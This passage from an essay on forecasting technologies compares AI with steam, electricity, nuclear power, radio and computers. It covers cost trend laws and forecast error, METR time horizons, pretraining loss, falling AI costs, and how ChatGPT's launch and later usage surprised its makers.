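The three kinds can also be hard to separate at the start. As Baily and colleagues note, demand for electric light led to central power stations. Someone who classed Edison's lamp as a one-time gain in 1879 would have been right about the lamp but missed the power system later built to supply it.

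Since growth figures can't yet settle the matter, Baily and colleagues look at the technology itself, and conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. As evidence that it resembles the dynamo, they cite its adoption, its falling costs and the inventions that have followed from it. In their 2026 update, they calculate that the price of computing on graphics chips, which do most of the computing for AI, fell by about 24 per cent a year between 2007 and 2024. The follow-on inventions they list include the chat window, programs that write and test software on their own, and tools for connecting AI models to robots.

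However, many of these examples come from AI developers and their suppliers, while a general-purpose technology is supposed to prompt invention in the industries that use it. The evidence from those industries is more mixed. Baily and colleagues found companies in health care, finance and electricity experimenting with generative AI to cut costs, with some disappointing results so far.

For the microscope, they report that scientists account for a much larger share of the use of Anthropic's model Claude than of the workforce. About 60 public companies a quarter have also mentioned AI in connection with research since 2023. Their patent evidence is less persuasive. AI patents rose by about half, but they reached that level in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Patents on AI are also evidence of research about AI rather than of the use of AI in research.

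Baily and colleagues also explain how generative AI could be a general-purpose technology without visibly speeding up growth. The current growth rate already includes the contribution of earlier digital technologies. If the contribution from older machine learning is fading, generative AI has to make up for that loss before it can raise the growth rate.

### One technology or a system?

Vannuccini and Prytkova doubt that AI is a general-purpose technology, which they think of as a single component that many industries build into their products. AI, by contrast, combines algorithms, computing hardware and data, each with its own industry and rate of progress. They prefer to call it a large technical system, a term from the history of technology for systems such as railways, telephone networks and electricity supply.

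A technological system can advance only as fast as its weakest part allows, and historians call a part that has fallen behind a reverse salient. A driverless car needs more accurate algorithms, but also chips that work fast without draining the battery. A drug company or hospital wants algorithms whose results it can explain, and medical data that privacy rules may keep out of reach, a problem better chips won't solve. The firms that build the system also influence its design, and once it is large enough it becomes hard to redirect. So a forecaster needs to know which part is holding back the rest and who controls it, as well as how fast the algorithms are improving.

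Vannuccini and Prytkova's other objection was that AI had many uses but was not widely used. In the 2017 figures they cite, fewer than 3 per cent of American firms were using or testing any one AI technique. In 2019 AI jobs made up 2.4 per cent of postings in the information sector and less everywhere else. The objection is much weaker now, given the Census Bureau's figure of 17 per cent for March 2026. Baily and colleagues also report that 31 per cent of information-sector postings mentioned AI skills in May 2026, with an average of 7 per cent across all sectors. AI use has clearly risen, though the exact increase is unclear because the surveys define AI differently.

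The argument about systems still holds with the new figures, but it doesn't rule out AI being a general-purpose technology. Baily and colleagues list electricity and railways as general-purpose technologies, and historians also treat railways and electricity supply as large technical systems, so AI could be both.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power shows that people can mistake a new technology for a general-purpose one. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He also looked forward to fast, safe travel by sea and air, longer lives and an end to famine. The United States spent about fifteen years and a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, which never flew, and launched a nuclear cargo ship, the *Savannah*, in 1959. Ford displayed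 a model of a car with a small reactor in the back, and government scientists planned to dig harbours with nuclear explosions.

General Electric's research director had been less hopeful, describing atomic power at the start of the decade as an exceptionally costly way to get energy. Historians still argue over whether Strauss meant the reactors of his day or nuclear fusion, which nobody had yet harnessed.

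Nuclear reactors supplied about 17 per cent of the world's electricity at their peak in the mid-1990s, and about 9 per cent by the mid-2020s. France has got around 70 per cent of its electricity from them. This is a success by the standards of most inventions, but far less than people expected in the 1950s.

The expectation about cost was wrong partly because it was based on the fuel. A small amount of uranium releases an enormous amount of energy, but most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant, and customers also pay for the wires. In the United States, plants became more expensive as builders gained experience, the reverse of the usual pattern. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia came into service in 2023 and 2024, seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. South Korea kept its costs down by building similar designs repeatedly,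 so rising costs were not inevitable.

The expectation about uses failed for more varied reasons. Heavy shielding and the danger of a crash ruled out reactors in cars and aircraft, and cargo ships could run more cheaply on oil. Reactors did come into lasting use in power stations, submarines, aircraft carriers and icebreakers, and for research and making medical isotopes.

Nuclear power also gave most customers nothing new to invent with. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from a coal plant, so a factory owner had no reason to redesign anything unless it became much cheaper. Hopes for many follow-on inventions therefore depended on the forecast of cheap power, and were disappointed when that forecast proved wrong.

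The case for generative AI is stronger in one respect, because many people already use it at work, whereas hardly anyone had used nuclear electricity when people predicted a nuclear age. But the early tests might well not have revealed the mistake about nuclear power. Governments were funding large-scale reactor research in the late 1950s, so patents and job advertisements would probably have shown fast growth and a wide range of intended uses.

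Bekar and colleagues proposed that a general-purpose technology must have no close substitutes. This requirement would have correctly ruled out nuclear power in 1955, because a coal plant could do the same job as a reactor. Vannuccini and Prytkova conclude that AI does not meet it, since firms could go back to older software or to people. But electric light would not have met it in 1885 either, because gas lamps were a close substitute. Electricity already had one use without a good rival, the telegraph, just as nuclear power in 1955 had submarines that could stay under water for weeks. An observer who applied the requirement to each technology's main use would have rejected both, and would have been wrong about electricity.

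## Improvement: when early performance misleads and when trends help

Anyone who compared electric light with gas in 1885 was comparing a young technology with a mature one. Rosenberg argues that forecasting is difficult in large part because new technologies usually arrive "in a very primitive condition" and find most of their uses only after long improvement. American firms spent about 80 per cent of their research budgets on improving existing products, according to the surveys he cites.

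The first electronic digital computer, the ENIAC, was more than 100 feet long and contained 18,000 vacuum tubes, which all had to work at once. If a tube lasted two years on average, a machine with that many would lose about one an hour. Before 1950 most people who considered the matter thought that a few computers could satisfy the whole world's demand, and Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market. Rosenberg thinks Watson was not necessarily far wrong about the machine that existed. The forecast failed because later computers were much smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable. (People also had a narrow idea of what computers were for.)

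In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while piston engines weighed slightly over one. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

Rosenberg treats both cases as failures to foresee improvement, but that description fits the turbine less well than the computer. Computers had to improve for several years before Watson's forecast proved wrong. The British engine appeared so soon after the committee's report that work on it must already have been well advanced. Knowing about that work would have helped the committee more than a theory of progress, and there was no series of earlier aircraft turbines from which to project a trend.

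Watson's mistake looks easier to avoid if technologies improve at a regular pace, because a forecaster can measure that pace and give less weight to how poor the machine is today.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals, in the best-known version every two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, study a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

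p(t) = p₀ e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. For transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimate μ at −0.50, a fall of about 39 per cent a year. The cost of solar panels has fallen more slowly, by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Coal, by contrast, costs about the same as it did in 1890.

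Wright's law is older. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost depends on how many units manufacturers have made:

c(x) = c₁ x^(−b)

Here x is the total number of units made so far, c₁ is the cost of the first, and b measures how quickly costs fall with experience. If every doubling of total output cuts the cost by 20 per cent, b is about 0.32, and the thousandth unit costs about 11 per cent as much as the first.

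Moore's law says that prices fall over time, while under Wright's law they fall only as more units are produced, so a forecaster using Wright's law has to predict production as well. If Wright's law holds, Watson's forecast of a market for only a few computers would have been partly self-fulfilling, because an industry that built so few would have learned little about making them cheaply.

Past data hardly separate the two laws. Suppose that total output grows by a constant percentage each year, so that x = x₀ e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

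c = c₁ x₀^(−b) e^(−bgt)

which is Moore's law with μ = −bg. Béla Nagy and colleagues compared the two on historical data in 2013 and found that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law "not far behind", according to the abstract quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). Farmer and Lafond call the result a rough tie. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that in the vast majority of cases the two laws missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. A forecaster who gets the same answer from both should therefore take little comfort from it.

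### How quickly a trend goes wrong

The traditional way to extend a trend is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and treat any departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead treat progress as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change in y), and n is a random shock. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's actual cost rather than from a fixed trend line, so a shortage or a lucky discovery shifts every later cost.

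A forecast from this model can go wrong in two ways. More shocks will arrive before the target date. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from a limited record, and any mistake in it grows with every year of the forecast. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error is

E[(error / K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock. In the last bracket, the τ term comes from the accumulating shocks and the τ²/m term from error in estimating the drift. The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster having to estimate K too. The formula works only if m is greater than 3.

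In an invented example, a technology costs 100 today and has been getting cheaper by about 10 per cent a year (μ = −0.10). K is 0.10, roughly what Farmer and Lafond found for technologies improving at that speed. The forecast cost in twenty years is 14. The last column below shows how far a typical error would move that forecast in either direction.

| Yearly changes observed (m) | Shocks (τ) | Mistake in drift (τ²/m) | Sum | Sum × (m − 1)/(m − 3) | Cost in 20 years |
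|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 200 | 3 to 56 |
| 50 | 20 | 8 | 28 | 29 | 8 to 23 |

With five years of data, the forecaster can say that the technology will probably get cheaper, but not whether it will cost half as much or a thirtieth as much. With fifty years of data, the typical error is less than a factor of two. A longer record would add little, because the shocks alone would leave a range of about 9 to 21 even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

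In the formula, τ²/m is larger than τ whenever the forecast horizon, τ, is longer than the past record, m, so error in the estimated drift then becomes the main problem. People usually want to know what a new technology will be like decades from now but have only a few years of data about it.

Farmer and Lafond tested their method by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies as if from various past dates, making more than 6,000 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew about as they expected, once they allowed for good years tending to follow good years. Trends sometimes broke, but in their view not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

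The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive over the period. Someone forecasting in 1955 would not have known to leave it out. Their results show how well trends work for technologies that do improve, but an investor in a new technology also needs to know whether it will improve. The experts hardly did better on nuclear power, though. For several decades, their forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

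Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing improved fastest in the set. Its cost fell by more than half each year, and its typical shock was about as large as its yearly improvement. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations, or that investors in technology face the usual trade-off between risk and return.

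### Three trends in AI

AI has improved faster than any technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, and researchers have measured its progress for only a few years. One of the most widely quoted measures is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If a model succeeds on half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, its time horizon is one hour, however quickly the model itself works.

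METR at first found that the longest time horizon was doubling about every seven months. In January 2026 it enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and calculated the trend again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old results for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
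| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress looks faster in recent years with either set of tasks, but changing the tasks also made it look faster. The new set lowered the estimate for one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In November 2026, after another change of tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

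Another trend is in how well a model predicts text before its developers train it to do anything else. The usual measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average of this number over a large body of text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of 0.25 would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, so a lower loss means better prediction.

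In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures for 13 models, tested on OpenAI's own code, in a post proposing loss as a common measure of progress (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next word rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 17 per cent a year after it.

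Cost has fallen fastest of all. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. Cheaper hardware explains little of this, since Baily and colleagues' figure for graphics chips, a fall of 24 per cent a year, is only a 1.3-fold improvement. Most of the rest presumably came from better models and more efficient ways of running them.

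How fast the cost falls also depends on the score required. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under eighteen months, a rate of more than 80-fold a year and far above the average.

### When the slope changes

A change of slope that looks small on a graph can soon make a large difference. The next table projects forward from METR's 27 hours in November 2026, using the original doubling time and the current one.

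| Time horizon after | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90 hours | 270 hours |
| 2 years | 290 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 3 years | 950 hours | 28,000 hours |

Assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, the two forecasts for the end of 2029 are about half a year and fourteen years of work. METR has found both doubling times in its own data at different times.

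Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI progress and now works at METR, described underestimating such a change in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, on Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she forecast 24 to allow for a possible speed-up. In February a new model scored about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66, and she raised her forecast to more than 100. Nobody can check either forecast exactly, because METR has since moved to a harder set of tasks.

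A forecaster who thinks the slope has changed also has less data to work with. METR's record goes back to 2019, but if the pace changed in 2024, the earlier years are little help in estimating the new pace. OpenAI's loss figures provide even less data, because the steeper line began in February 2026 and was only nine months old by November. In any forecast more than nine months ahead, most of the error would come from the estimate of the slope. Farmer and Lafond's formula also assumes a constant drift, so it doesn't account for another change in slope.

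Trends can also bend downwards. Many processes follow an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. On the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate at any moment is

k × (1 − y/L)

where k is the initial growth rate, y the current level and L the ceiling. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, growth is still 99 per cent of its initial rate, and noisy data would hide the difference. At 10 per cent of the ceiling, it is 90 per cent. The early part of the curve therefore contains almost no information about where the ceiling is.

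In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that growth had already passed its steepest point. METR had fitted the same type of curve and placed that point far in the future. METR's later measurements so far favour continued exponential growth, but they do not rule out a ceiling.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures. It compared eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and one that reaches infinity at a finite date, by fitting each to the early data and checking how well it predicted the rest. The best fit overall used one line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But on any single measure several other curves did about as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a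 growth rate.

More curve-fitting is unlikely to resolve this. A forecaster has to ask why the slope changed, because only some causes persist. One explanation for the change in OpenAI's loss figures is that the company was catching up. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. The figures fit this account reasonably well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the recent slope. That average is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one.

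Another explanation is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR estimated in early November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Better AI could then speed up research further and make the slope steeper still.

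The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI progress is accelerating continuously. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody attributed the first speed-up to AI doing research, because AI systems were not yet good enough to help much. The second might have come from Anthropic adopting the same training method a year later. If so, each company has had a single boost, and the industry-wide trend combines the two into what looks like continuous acceleration.

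Reinforcement learning is a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of all computing and could no longer grow faster than the rest. METR's estimate for November still shows the faster pace, so if the prediction is right, the slowdown will most likely come in 2027.

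### Whether the measure is the right one

A trend is useful only if it measures what people care about or something that moves with it. Farmer and Lafond had trouble with this even for ordinary goods. Their price series for televisions ignores decades of improvement in picture quality, whereas a kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same in any decade.

Measures of AI capability have no natural unit like the kilowatt-hour. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a test score can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much. A small rise in score could reflect a large gain in ability, and a large rise could reflect a small one. Judging whether AI is accelerating requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains, and the answer can change with the scale. For example, a time horizon that doubles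 every four months is a steepening curve when plotted in hours but a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

Loss has a precise definition but covers only part of what makes a model capable. Anthropic's chief science officer notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training but leaves out reinforcement learning (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Ivanov estimates that, at a fixed loss, models that anyone can download still improve about half as fast as the best models do overall (*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*).

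The reverse has also happened. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times faster, two broader indices of capability did not accelerate similarly. To explain the gap, METR offers the hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Forecasts of capability based on loss would have predicted too little progress in 2024 and probably too much in 2026.

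Time horizons are closer to what people want to know, but Cotra doubts that they will still track ability as they get longer. Fixing one bug is an hour-long task that can't usefully be divided, but a year-long software project is usually many shorter tasks, just as an arithmetic test with a hundred questions is a hundred half-minute tasks. If so, a model that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to do a year's worth by dividing it up, and its time horizon would jump without a comparable gain in ability. She expects this to work only partly, because dividing up a large project well is itself a long task.

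The measured tasks may also be unusually favourable to AI. Three of Epoch AI's four measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. The measure that showed no acceleration allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools. METR's November tests included work that needs more judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

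The cost of reaching a given score avoids some of these problems, because dollars are a fixed unit and the score stays the same. It is the closest AI equivalent to the price of a watt of solar capacity. But a solar watt is as useful now as it was in 1956, while people may lose interest in an old score once models can do something harder. A similar trend in the cost of arithmetic would have shown Watson that the ENIAC was a poor guide to later computers. To estimate the market, he would still have had to work out what people would do with arithmetic once it was almost free.

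## Why the eventual uses could not be listed in advance

Watson would have had to list uses that nobody had yet tried to predict what people would do with nearly free arithmetic. Inventors and industry leaders had already failed to write good lists of uses for steam, the telephone and radio, for partly different reasons. In several of these cases, though, somebody had named the use that later mattered most long before it became practical or profitable.

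### Steam: a pump finds other work

Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine of 1712 to pump water out of mines. Its rocking beam worked the pump, and it burned so much coal that it was practical mainly at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. According to Rosenberg, people long regarded the steam engine only as a pump. He argues that many major inventions begin as the answer to one narrow problem and turn out to be useful in places their inventors never considered.

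Each new use required a different engine. In 1769 James Watt patented a condenser that saved so much coal that engines became economical far from coalfields. In 1781 he patented gears that turned the rocking of the engine's beam into rotation, so that steam could drive textile machinery directly. Boats and locomotives needed engines with much more power for their weight, which other engineers built after 1800 using high-pressure steam. Before the Civil War, Americans used steam engines more for transport than for manufacturing. Later in the century steam engines also generated electricity. Steam turbines then replaced them in power stations, and electric motors replaced them in factories.

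But Rosenberg's "exclusively" is too strong. Thomas Savery patented an earlier steam pump in 1698, and the patent's title included giving motion to "all sorts of mill work". He also thought steam might be useful on ships, though he left that to people who knew the sea. In the 1740s the ironworks at Coalbrookdale used a Newcomen engine to lift water back above the wheels that drove its bellows, so a steam pump was driving machinery indirectly. People could imagine using steam in mills and ships, but they lacked an engine good enough for either and could not tell that these uses would one day outgrow the draining of mines.

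### The telephone: an addition to the telegraph

Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent was titled "Improvement in Telegraphy". The title fairly described where the telephone came from, although Rosenberg calls it "glaringly misleading". Bell's backers were paying him to find a way to send several telegraph messages along one wire at once, and much of the patent deals with that problem.

Rosenberg uses the title to illustrate how people tend to see a new technology as "a mere supplement" to the one it will eventually replace. In the 1830s and 1840s, people expected railways to serve places too hilly for canals and bring traffic to the canals. In 1915 the telephone engineer J. J. Carty expected the wireless telephone mainly to extend the wired one to places wires could not reach. The telephone's early promoters likewise saw it as a business instrument for short messages, such as the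 terms of a contract. Western Union, the telegraph company, reportedly turned down Bell's patent at $100,000. In 1879 it was willing to leave the telephone business if Bell kept out of telegraphy, which made sense if the telephone was going to remain a sideline.

A forecaster who sees an invention as a supplement to an existing service will look for gaps in that service. The resulting list of uses may be accurate, but it leaves out everything the old service could never offer. Nobody used the telegraph for long chats with family, so social telephone calls did not look like a gap. American telephone companies discouraged such calls for decades and began to promote them seriously only in the 1920s.

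The patent's title is weak evidence of what Bell expected. In March 1878 he described to British investors a network that would connect houses, shops and factories through a central office, and eventually connect cities to each other. The first commercial telephone exchange had by then been open in Connecticut for two months, so he could base his prediction on some early use as well as on the apparatus.

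### Radio: who wants to listen?

Marconi understood wireless equipment as well as anyone, but he expected ships, navies and newspapers to use it for private messages and did not foresee public broadcasting. Anyone within range could pick up a wireless signal. Broadcasting depends on this, but it was a defect for private messages, and Marconi worked on tuning partly to reduce it. Rosenberg repeats a story about the first time somebody proposed public broadcasting to a man who later became a leader of the industry. The only regular use the man could think of was Sunday sermons, because only preachers regularly addressed a mass public.

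David Sarnoff, who worked for Marconi's American company, proposed selling a "radio music box" that would bring music and news into the home. Rosenberg credits him with the imagination that Marconi lacked. Sarnoff later dated his proposal to 1915, but historians have not found the original. The surviving full text comes from a 1920 memo, and the earliest firm evidence of the proposal in company correspondence is from 1916.

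How impressive Sarnoff's forecast was depends on its date. Lee de Forest had transmitted opera from New York in 1910, and by 1920 amateurs were regularly listening to records over the air. In 1915 or 1916, Sarnoff would have been forecasting a mass market, though not broadcasting itself. By 1920, he would largely have been describing what hobbyists already did and adding a plan to make money from it.

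The need for broadcasting was visible even earlier, in telephone services. From 1893, subscribers in Budapest listened at home to news and concerts sent over telephone wires. For some years, a telephone company was sending programmes to an audience while the pioneers of radio planned for private messages, roughly the reverse of how the two technologies were later used. Someone listing the uses of wireless in 1900 could have thought of broadcasting by looking at what people did with telephones.

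### The computer: uses in distant industries

Howard Aiken, who had designed some of the first large computers at Harvard, thought of them as machines for difficult scientific problems. In 1956 he said that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to share its basic logic with one for making out department store bills, he would regard this as "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". He was already wrong, because the British catering firm Lyons had been doing office work on its own computer since 1951, and General Electric had put a payroll on one in 1954.

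Even someone who knew that computers could do office work would have had trouble foreseeing what they did for aviation. Rosenberg lists the effects:

- Engineers used supercomputers for much of the research that had needed wind tunnels, and designed the wings of the Boeing 747, 757 and 767 with the help of computers.
- Computers took over many tasks in the cockpit, and pilots trained in simulators.
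- Airlines combined computers with weather satellites to find the fastest winds, which probably saved them more than $1 billion a year in fuel.
- Seat reservations and air traffic control came to depend on computers.

He suggests that computers changed commercial air travel at least as much as the industry's own research did.

Nobody in 1950 could easily have written this list, because the knowledge it required was spread across industries. Airline managers knew how hard it was to keep track of seats, and computer engineers knew what their machines could do. In 1953 the president of American Airlines happened to sit next to an IBM salesman on a flight, and their conversation led to the airline's computerised reservation system. A forecaster would have needed many such conversations, in industries whose managers had no obvious reason to talk to a computer maker.

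### Exaptation

In 1982, Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the term exaptation for a trait that arose for one purpose, or for none, and now serves another. Feathers are the usual example, since they probably kept some dinosaurs warm, or helped them attract mates, long before any of their descendants flew. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has compared this process to the way people find new uses for inventions. A feather or a machine has many properties besides the one that first made it successful, and a change in circumstances can make one of the others valuable.

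The comparison explains why examining an invention more closely may not reveal its uses. Which of its properties will matter depends on what else comes to exist and what people come to want, so listing every use would require knowing those future circumstances. Medicine has some of the clearest cases. Doctors introduced beta-blockers for two heart conditions, irregular rhythm and angina. According to Rosenberg, they now prescribe them for more than twenty conditions, including high blood pressure and alcoholism, and discovered many of these uses only after the drugs were in use in cardiology.

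Steam is a less pure case, because engineers had to redesign the engine for almost every new job. The comparison still holds, since natural selection also reshaped feathers and wings once animals began to fly. A more important difference is that people can look ahead and search for new uses deliberately, which evolution cannot do. Rosenberg's example is the Walkman. Batteries, magnetic tape and earphones were all familiar, and Sony's Akio Morita saw that people would want to listen to music while walking. A technology's uses should therefore be somewhat more predictable than a feather's, at least for someone who knows what the technology's developers are looking for.

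### Would a better description have helped?

Thompson believed that an 18th-century writer could have predicted the future from the right description of the steam engine, as a lever for detaching economic growth from population growth. Anyone who wrote that in 1780 would have needed grounds for at least three beliefs:

1. Steam would do work in most industries, not just in mines.
2. Engines would keep improving enough to raise output for generations.
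3. Population would not grow as fast as output.

Some people had good reason to believe that steam would spread. Matthew Boulton, Watt's business partner, told the writer James Boswell in 1776 that he sold "what all the world desires to have", meaning power. In 1781 he wrote to Watt that people in London, Manchester and Birmingham were "steam mill mad". Their friend Erasmus Darwin, Charles Darwin's grandfather, predicted specific uses in a poem of 1791, writing that steam would soon "drag the slow barge, or drive the rapid car".

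The evidence for lasting improvement was weaker. Watt's engine needed far less coal than Newcomen's, but two or three models were too few to establish a trend. Adam Smith used the steam engine in *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776 as an example of how workers improve machines. He did not treat it as a new source of growth, and he thought a country could eventually become as rich as its land and situation allowed and then stop growing.

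Past evidence about population would have misled a forecaster. More food and work had generally led to more people, who used up most of the gain, and Thomas Malthus made this a general principle in 1798. The population of Great Britain did more than triple during the 19th century, but output grew faster, and from the 1870s couples began to have fewer children, for reasons historians still dispute. Thompson's description therefore includes a fact about families that nobody could have learned by studying an engine.

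The best description of the steam engine available in 1780 was probably Boulton's, that it was a source of power. This was better than calling it a pump, because it suggested that the engine could drive mills, boats and carriages. But it was just as easy to imagine uses that wouldn't work. Erasmus Darwin, for example, predicted flying chariots driven by steam, which never became practical. Boulton's description also gave people no way to tell which use would come first or matter most.

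The computer supports Thompson's argument better, because a broad enough description existed before the machine did. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that could carry out any calculation that someone could write down rules for. Making out a bill is such a calculation, so what Aiken called a coincidence followed from a result published twenty years before his remark. A better description can stop a forecaster from wrongly ruling out a use, but Turing's result did not show which calculations people would pay for.

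### ChatGPT and its first users

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described ChatGPT in broad terms when he released it on 30 November 2022. He wrote that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal" and that people would talk to the computer and get what they wanted (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He still underestimated the response, and said some six weeks later that he would have expected about a tenth as much of everything (Kahn, 2023).

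ChatGPT was also something of an exaptation. OpenAI first thought of the chat window as a way to improve its language models, because conversations provide constant feedback for training. Kahn writes that testers weren't sure what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data. Its president, Greg Brockman, later told *Forbes* that nobody on the team had thought "This is really useful" (quoted in Willison).

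Staff also discussed releasing a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), but John Schulman, a co-founder, argued for keeping it general. ChatGPT passed one million users in five days. In an internal poll, most employees had guessed that it would attract between 10,000 and 50,000, and colleagues had dismissed a suggestion of one million as wildly optimistic. An account quoted by Willison (2023) describes a betting pool in which the highest guess was 100,000.

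Testing the model would not have corrected these guesses. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) is based on interviews with four of the people who made the chatbot. They said that programmers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year, and that ChatGPT's scores on standard tests were not very different from those of the earlier models. One promising sign was that about a tenth of the roughly fifty friends and relatives who tried the prototype used it every day, and two of them kept it open for 12 to 16 hours at a time. But a demonstration of a chatbot earlier that year had attracted almost no interest, and Facebook had just withdrawn a chatbot that invented research. Given this mixed evidence, the staff's low guesses were more reasonable than they look now.

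ChatGPT's form was also hard to predict. In December 2024 its head of product told The Verge that he would be "very surprised" if it still looked like a chatbot a year later. Nine months later, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) still described exchanging text messages as the most typical way of using it.

### What people do with it now

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Each month, OpenAI uses a language model to sort a million of these users' requests by topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) gives the latest results.

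| Share of requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Requests related to work, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

OpenAI's staff had considered a tool for meetings, writing or coding. Writing was a good guess, since it was the largest category in 2024. Two years later, writing and technical help together made up 26 per cent of requests. A tool limited to meetings, writing and coding would have missed most of what people now ask for, unless a large share of the other requests concerns meetings.

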